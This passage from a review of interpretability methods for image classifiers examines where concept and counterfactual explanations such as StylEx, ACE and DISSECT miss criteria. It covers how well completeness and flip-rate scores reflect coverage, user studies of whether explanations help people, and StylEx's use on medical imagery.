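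StylEx's classifier loss discourages omissions that matter to the decision, but StylEx can still miss rare features. In the earlier retinal example, leaving out the deposits added 1.76 to the loss for a photograph, but if only 1% of the photographs have them, the omission adds less than 0.02 to the average loss.

Diffusion models also omit or underrepresent some concepts. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) generated an image from the caption of each real photograph and compared the two sets using a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 concepts. Across four models (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky), the missing or underrepresented concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, while wood backgrounds and palm trees appeared too often. Newer models may have different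 gaps, and the comparison can't find a concept that the autoencoder doesn't represent.

A model may also contain a concept that a text prompt can't reach. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) trained models on captioned pictures of two coloured shapes and made some concepts scarcer. The models' ability to produce a concept rose sharply once the number of pictures containing it passed a low threshold. Prompts stopped working well as the data got worse, but the researchers could often still produce the concept by adding a vector inside the model.

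This matters for methods like DEXTER, which search through words and may miss something the generator could depict. An auditor looking for an unknown criterion can't simply switch to the vector approach, because Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found the vector using example images of the target concept, which the auditor doesn't have.

### Patterns people cannot see

A pattern too faint for people to see may be present in ACE's segments or have its own activation direction. Viewers will then name something visible that the examples share, or decide that the concept is meaningless. A generator may fail to reproduce the pattern, or may combine it with a visible edit that masks it.

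Auditors can look for signs that something is missing by running the classifier on both a photograph and the generator's unedited copy. If the two images look the same but get very different scores, the copy has lost or gained something that affects the classifier. Similar scores are weaker evidence that nothing is missing, particularly for StylEx, which trains its generator to make copies whose scores match the originals.

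### What high scores say about coverage

Completeness, the share of the classifier's above-chance accuracy that a set of concepts preserves, can be high even if an important criterion is missing. Suppose a melanoma classifier is right 90% of the time on a balanced test set and relies on ink in the 1% of photographs that contain it. Without a concept for ink, accuracy on those photographs might drop from 90% to 50%. Overall accuracy would drop only to 89.6%, so completeness would be

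$$\frac{0.896 - 0.5}{0.9 - 0.5} = 0.99.$$

Omitting a spurious feature can even improve the score. If ink makes the classifier mistake harmless lesions for melanomas in 2% of the test photographs, predictions from concepts that exclude ink might classify those photographs correctly. Accuracy would then rise to 92% and completeness to 1.05. Measuring agreement with the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels would reveal this problem, but would hardly help detect the omission of a feature that affects only a few photographs.

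A high flip rate shows that a method's edits can change most decisions, but the classifier may also use criteria the method missed. In DISSECT's test, the decision depended on two criteria, a red object or a cyan floor. The modified version of Progressive Exaggeration found only one of them, yet 99.7% of its images fell on the requested side of the decision. DISSECT found both and scored 98.7%. StylEx's perfect flip rate on retinal images therefore doesn't show that it found every sign of disease the classifier uses.

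Low scores are more informative. For example, ten edits changed only a quarter of the cat and dog predictions, so those ten coordinates didn't account for most decisions.

In the table, E marks entries supported by experiments and R marks those based on reasoning about how the method works. An E next to "yes" means a method of that kind has found such a criterion at least once, not that it always will.

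| Criterion | Segments | Activation directions | Binary switches | Generator search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local part or texture | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Yes, for strokes (E) | Yes, if the generator draws it (E) |
| Size | No, resizing hides it (E) | Possibly (R) | Unlikely (R) | Yes (E) |
| Colour over the whole image | Unlikely (R) | Possibly (R) | Unlikely (R) | Possibly (R) |
| Absence of something | No (R) | Only if other classes supply the concept (R) | Yes (E) | Yes, by adding it (E) |
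| Spatial relation | No, only the parts (R) | Possibly, in late layers (R) | Only a part in a fixed place (E) | Sometimes, as with asymmetry (E) |
| Rare feature | Unlikely (R) | Unlikely with few concepts (R) | Unlikely with few switches (R) | Only if the generator has learned it (R) |
| Combination of features | The parts, but not that both are needed (R) | Yes, if the search weakens several concepts at once (R) | Yes, from images with the full combination (E) | Single edits can miss it (R); DISSECT's controls can merge it (E) |
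| Pattern people cannot see | No (R) | Found but not recognised (R) | No (R) | Can be hidden in a visible edit (R) |

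## Do the explanations help people identify what a classifier relies on?

An auditor may recognise what changed in an edited photograph without being able to name it, or name it without knowing whether the classifier relies on it. For example, people can match two animations of the same facial change without having a word for it, and they can all agree on the word "glasses" when the classifier is responding to wrinkles. Explanations are meant to help people say what the classifier relies on, but the participant tests in ACE and StylEx measured only recognition and naming.

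Testing whether people can *use* a concept requires a classifier with known criteria, and questions about the classifier instead of the pictures.

### Two invented animals

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, ran such a test with Two4Two, a program that generates pictures of two made-up animals. Each animal has four blocks for its spine and four for its legs. A "Peeky" has one pair of legs shifted towards the middle of its body, and a "Stretchy" has that pair shifted outwards. On a scale from 0 to 1, Peekies have leg positions up to 0.52 and Stretchies from 0.48, so leg position doesn't distinguish the two animals between those values.

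The researchers linked two other properties, colour and block shape, to the type of animal. In the ambiguous range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour could help the classifier tell them apart. Clear Peekies mostly had cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly round ones, but shape didn't help in the ambiguous range. Background colour and posture (how the animal bends and turns) were unrelated to the type of animal.

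A classifier doesn't necessarily learn a planted bias, so the researchers changed one property at a time and recorded the effect on the trained classifier. Changing the legs altered 41.7% of predictions, colour 7.1%, shape 3.9%, bending 3.6% and background 2.6%. Shape and bending altered nearly the same share of predictions, and bending typically moved the score slightly more. But shape tended to move the score in a consistent direction, which accounted for 31% of the variation in its effect, while bending moved it either way at random. The study therefore counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. This is reasonable, but a participant also had some reason to call posture relevant, since bending did change some predictions.

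Each participant saw one of three displays, all with 50 images:

- The *baseline* showed ordinary pictures in five columns, sorted by the classifier's score from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.
- The *counterfactual* display showed one animal per row, changing as the score changed. The classifier was an invertible neural network, which can turn altered activations back into an image without a separate generator.
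- The *concept* display showed five concepts from a matrix factorisation modelled on ICE, each with example pictures in which the matching region was highlighted.

Participants then marked each of the five properties as relevant or irrelevant to the system. Sixt and colleagues chose this question partly because people in their pilot studies had judged a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

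A preliminary study with 50 people tested only the baseline. Of the 43 whose answers the researchers kept, 86% were right about the legs but only 49% about colour, so a better explanation could still improve the results. The main study collected answers from 240 people, all with academic degrees, who had watched three tutorial videos and passed comprehension tests. The researchers analysed 192 of these after removing answers that were copied or showed serious misunderstandings. The table gives the share of correct answers.

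| Property | Correct answer | Baseline | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Relevant | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than looking at pictures and predictions alone. They did make people better at noticing that the classifier relied on the legs and colour, the two properties that influenced it most. The role of colour is hard to notice without counterfactuals because colour matters mainly for ambiguous animals, and many people expected a relevant property to hold in every picture. One participant argued that colour couldn't matter because both kinds of animal came in blue. A row of counterfactuals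 shows a single animal's colour changing along with the score.

But counterfactuals made people worse at judging the background. According to measurements from a separate network, the background changed by an average of 0.045 along the rows, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for colour and 0.66 for the legs. Twenty-one people mentioned the background change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. Even slight entanglement can give people a false impression of what the classifier uses. The researchers hadn't planned to compare individual properties, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall result.

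People shown the concept display did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so it seems to have misled them. About 81% called the background relevant, and only 32% called colour relevant. Their comments partly explain this. They expected the display to pick out a relevant property completely and consistently, but one person complained that in every picture the highlighting covered at least the whole animal. Such highlighting could refer to the animal's colour, shape or posture.

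### A task that suited counterfactuals

Sixt and colleagues designed Two4Two to be difficult for methods that highlight regions. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, and leg position is a relation between distant blocks. Before collecting any data, they predicted that concept-based explanations would do worse than the baseline. Highlighting a patch would probably have helped much more if the classifier had relied on a ruler beside a skin lesion or the lettering on a van.

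The concept method was also at a disadvantage. ICE normally uses NMF, but this network's activations include negative numbers, so the researchers used a factorisation that can handle them. PCA can too, and its concepts did badly in ICE's own user study. The five concepts were only weakly correlated with the classifier's score (0.21 to 0.34), so they may have been of little use even to someone who understood them perfectly.

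The counterfactuals came from an invertible classifier, which is its own generator, so the images can't leave out something the classifier uses. StylEx and the diffusion methods lack this advantage. Most classifiers aren't invertible, so we can't infer from the 84.5% how well people would do with StylEx.

All participants received the list of five properties, so they had to decide whether colour mattered but didn't have to think of colour themselves. Separating these two tasks is useful in an experiment, but someone auditing a melanoma classifier wouldn't be given a list that includes "surgical ink". The short list probably also helped the baseline, since people can check five properties one by one across 50 simple pictures. This would be harder with photographs, which vary in far more ways.

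Sixt and colleagues add that they tested only one arrangement of biases, and that the best way to display each method is still unknown. The results give strong reason not to assume that discovered concepts help people, but don't establish a general ranking of the two approaches.

### Predicting the classifier's answer

Researchers can also test understanding by asking people to predict the classifier's answers on new pictures. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) did this for six kinds of heatmap, recruiting 1,150 people and analysing answers from 723. In each of three training sessions, participants saw five images with the classifier's predictions, and some also saw heatmaps. After each session, everyone predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without heatmaps.

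The researchers measured the usefulness of an explanation as

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big[\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big]}{P\big[\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big]},$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the guess of a person who has studied $K$ images with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the guess of a person who has studied the same images without them. A value above 1 means that the explanations helped.

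One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After the last session, people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted its answers correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had trained without heatmaps, which gives a usefulness of 1.34. For a classifier that told two plant families apart by their leaves, three of the six kinds of heatmap helped significantly, though the effect was smaller. None of the six helped significantly for a classifier of red foxes and kit foxes.

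Knowing which part of an image a classifier relies on nearly explains its decision if that part is snow, but not if the classifier distinguishes two species of fox with similar ears and snouts. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked similar in both classes. This supports the argument for concepts and counterfactuals, but the study tested neither, and its three tasks also differed in other ways.

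They found that heatmaps with better faithfulness scores weren't more useful to people, and may even have been slightly less useful. These scores measure how fast a class score falls as a program deletes the pixels marked as important. CRAFT's advantage over TCAV in ranking concepts was measured with a similar deletion test, so it doesn't show whether CRAFT's rankings would help anyone understand a classifier.

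People can predict a classifier's answers without knowing its criterion. If snowy pictures are always bright, someone who thinks the classifier responds to brightness will predict its answers as well as someone who knows it responds to snow. Asking about individual properties, as Sixt and colleagues did, can expose this mistake, at least when the researchers can vary the properties separately.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied predictions from concepts that already had names. Each scene class is explained by a list of weights, such as +4.2 for a bed and −1.5 for a coffee table for "bedroom". The 125 participants saw either these lists or example images. Those with lists ticked the concepts they could see in a photograph, and a program used the weights to score four possible classes. The table counts a prediction as correct if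 the classifier's class had the highest score.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

The study used only photographs for which the correct ticks would lead to the classifier's answer, so anyone who ticked correctly would have predicted every answer. Even with this help, people predicted hardly better with the lists than with example images. They missed many of the concepts, although the lists named them. An auditor with unlabelled clusters or coordinates would also have to work out what each one means.

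### Different images, different explanations

Ramaswamy and colleagues also showed that an explanation can depend heavily on the photographs used to produce it. They explained the same scene classifier using two sets of concept-labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. For "hockey arena", a simple method that fits concept weights to the classifier's predictions produced grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Using Pascal also added dog to the explanation for "corn field".

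Other methods had the same problem. Each TCAV direction separated its own examples well, but the directions for the same concept in the two collections were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. A method that assigns concepts to individual units of the network gave 60 of 123 units very different labels depending on the collection. It labeled one unit "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

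Some concepts are also implausible as reasons for a prediction. Toilets, showers and bathtubs were harder for a simple model to detect from a network's activations than the class "bathroom". Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a classifier is unlikely to detect a bathroom by first detecting objects that are harder to detect.

These experiments used labelled concepts, so they don't measure how much the results of ACE or StylEx would change with different images. But both methods also search a particular set of images, so an auditor could repeat the search on a second set to see which concepts appear again. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images similar to the classifier's training images.

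### Newer studies

Several later studies still measure whether people recognise concepts or what they think of the explanations. *FaCT* (2025) tests whether people can find a meaning in a concept, and reports that its visualisations help with low-level patterns such as curves. In *LLEXICORP* (2025), 78% of responses agreed that the example images shared a visual pattern, and 75% of participants found the written summaries helpful. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) asks volunteers to judge whether there is "a clear causal relationship" between an explanation and a prediction. Nobody can tell whether a relationship is causal by looking at a picture, so the answers measure how plausible the explanation seems.

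*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) guards better against plausible but harmful explanations. Its 32 participants judged whether a prediction about a product photograph was correct and whether the explanation helped. An explanation counts as misleading if a person finds it helpful but misjudges the prediction. This still doesn't test whether the person knows the classifier's criterion, since someone can see a scratch without knowing what the classifier responded to.

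*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) combines concepts and counterfactuals instead of comparing them. Its method uses concepts to modify a photograph's representation and looks for the smallest set of concepts that changes a classifier's decision about whether the photograph is private.

Other researchers have automated part of the auditor's job. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses the language model Gemini 3 Pro to judge which concepts are relevant to a prediction. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches for spurious features without human inspection and finds graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Automation could save an auditor from reading long lists of concepts, but it doesn't show whether people understand the concepts that remain.

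### StylEx's attributes in front of medical experts

Medical images provide a more realistic test of whether experts can make sense of discovered attributes, but the right answers are not known. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) trained StylEx on eight classifiers of outer-eye photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Doctors can do some of the classifiers' tasks themselves, such as recognising a cataract, but do not learn to do others, such as telling a person's sex from a retina.

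The generator had 5,952 StyleSpace coordinates. The researchers discarded the first 2,048, which tended to make coarse and unrealistic changes, then raised and lowered each of the others on 1,000 images. They kept a coordinate if it changed the classifier's probability by more than 0.15 in enough of the images, typically about 10%, and if its effect had a consistent direction. This left 42 attributes across the eight classifiers.

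A panel of doctors, machine-learning engineers and social scientists watched each attribute change in five example images, together with the classifier's output. The doctors described the change first, the social scientists added their interpretations, and everyone reviewed the notes before a joint discussion. Some of the results were:

| Change in the image | Prediction it raised | Panel's interpretation |
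|---|---|---|
| Cloudy spokes in the lens | Cataract | Known sign |
| Narrower retinal arteries | High blood pressure | Known sign |
| Larger left ventricle of the heart | Abnormal X-ray | Known sign |
| Thicker eyeliner | Low haemoglobin (anaemia) | Probably confounding by sex and age |
| Darker X-ray | Abnormal X-ray | Probably differences in how hospitals X-ray sicker patients |
| Paler eyelid margin | High long-term blood sugar | Hypothesis: a gland disease linked to diabetes |
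| More visible blood vessels behind the retina | Male sex | Unexplained, and contrary to earlier research |

The known signs are good evidence that StylEx can find medically meaningful properties, but they don't show how often it does. The panel had time for only 15 of the 42 attributes. An expert in each field had selected those 15, partly because the changes were easy to see and physiologically plausible, a choice that favours known signs. Several panel members also co-wrote the paper. Lang and colleagues report that experts couldn't interpret some of the attributes.

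The experts read one another's notes, so their discussions did not test whether they would name attributes consistently. The discussions do show how names can change. The engineers called one attribute "eye makeup", and the panel narrowed it to the thickness and density of black eyeliner. Even the published paper calls the X-ray attribute underexposure in one place and overexposure in another.

The tasks suited StylEx too, since hospitals take X-rays and retinal photographs in standard positions against plain backgrounds. Lang and colleagues expect more difficulty with photographs of skin, which vary in lighting, angle and background. They didn't compare StylEx with any other explanation method.

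### From a hypothesis to a finding

StylEx may well be right that the classifier uses eyeliner. Eyeliner is marked "confounding" in the table because it doesn't cause anaemia, and probably goes with it because women are more likely both to wear eyeliner and to be anaemic. The researchers had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and thicker eyeliner raised its prediction of "female", which supports this explanation.

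Suppose 20 of 100 women and 5 of 100 men are anaemic. Half of the women wear eyeliner, including 10 of the anaemic ones, and none of the men do. Then 10 of the 50 people with eyeliner are anaemic (20%), compared with 15 of the 150 without it (10%). Eyeliner seems to double the risk, but among women the rate is 20% with or without it, so comparing people of the same sex reveals the confounding. The panel suggested the same kind of check for several attributes, such as analysing X-rays taken sitting separately from those taken standing.

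The hypothesis about pale eyelids combines a claim about the classifier with a claim about patients, and each needs its own evidence. To confirm that the classifier relies on pallor, researchers would have to measure the colour of the eyelid margin and check that the edit changes little else. They could then recolour only that strip in real photographs. If the prediction of high blood sugar rises about as much as it did with the original edit, pallor is probably the reason.

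To confirm that pale eyelids are linked to high blood sugar, researchers would need new patients, ideally from other clinics, and graders who assess the pallor without knowing the blood results. They would also need to compare patients of similar age and sex, and account for makeup and medication. All the patients in the original photographs had diabetes and attended a screening programme in Los Angeles, so the link might not hold in other groups. Examining the eyelid glands would test the proposed explanation, and following patients over time would help show whether high blood sugar comes before the pallor.

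The classifier was fairly weak. Given one patient with high blood sugar and one without, it gave the higher score to the patient with high blood sugar about 70% of the time, below the roughly 80% that the study had required for including a classifier. The classifier could therefore rely on pale eyelids even if they are of little use for predicting whether an individual patient has high blood sugar.

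Existing data can sometimes answer part of the question. The same classifier treated a thick pale ring around the cornea as a sign of *lower* blood sugar. This surprised the doctors, because both the ring and high blood sugar become more common with age. Researchers who knew the screening programme pointed out that it refers patients with serious diabetic eye disease elsewhere, so the older patients who remain tend to be healthier. The team then plotted blood sugar and eye disease against age, and the plots supported this explanation.
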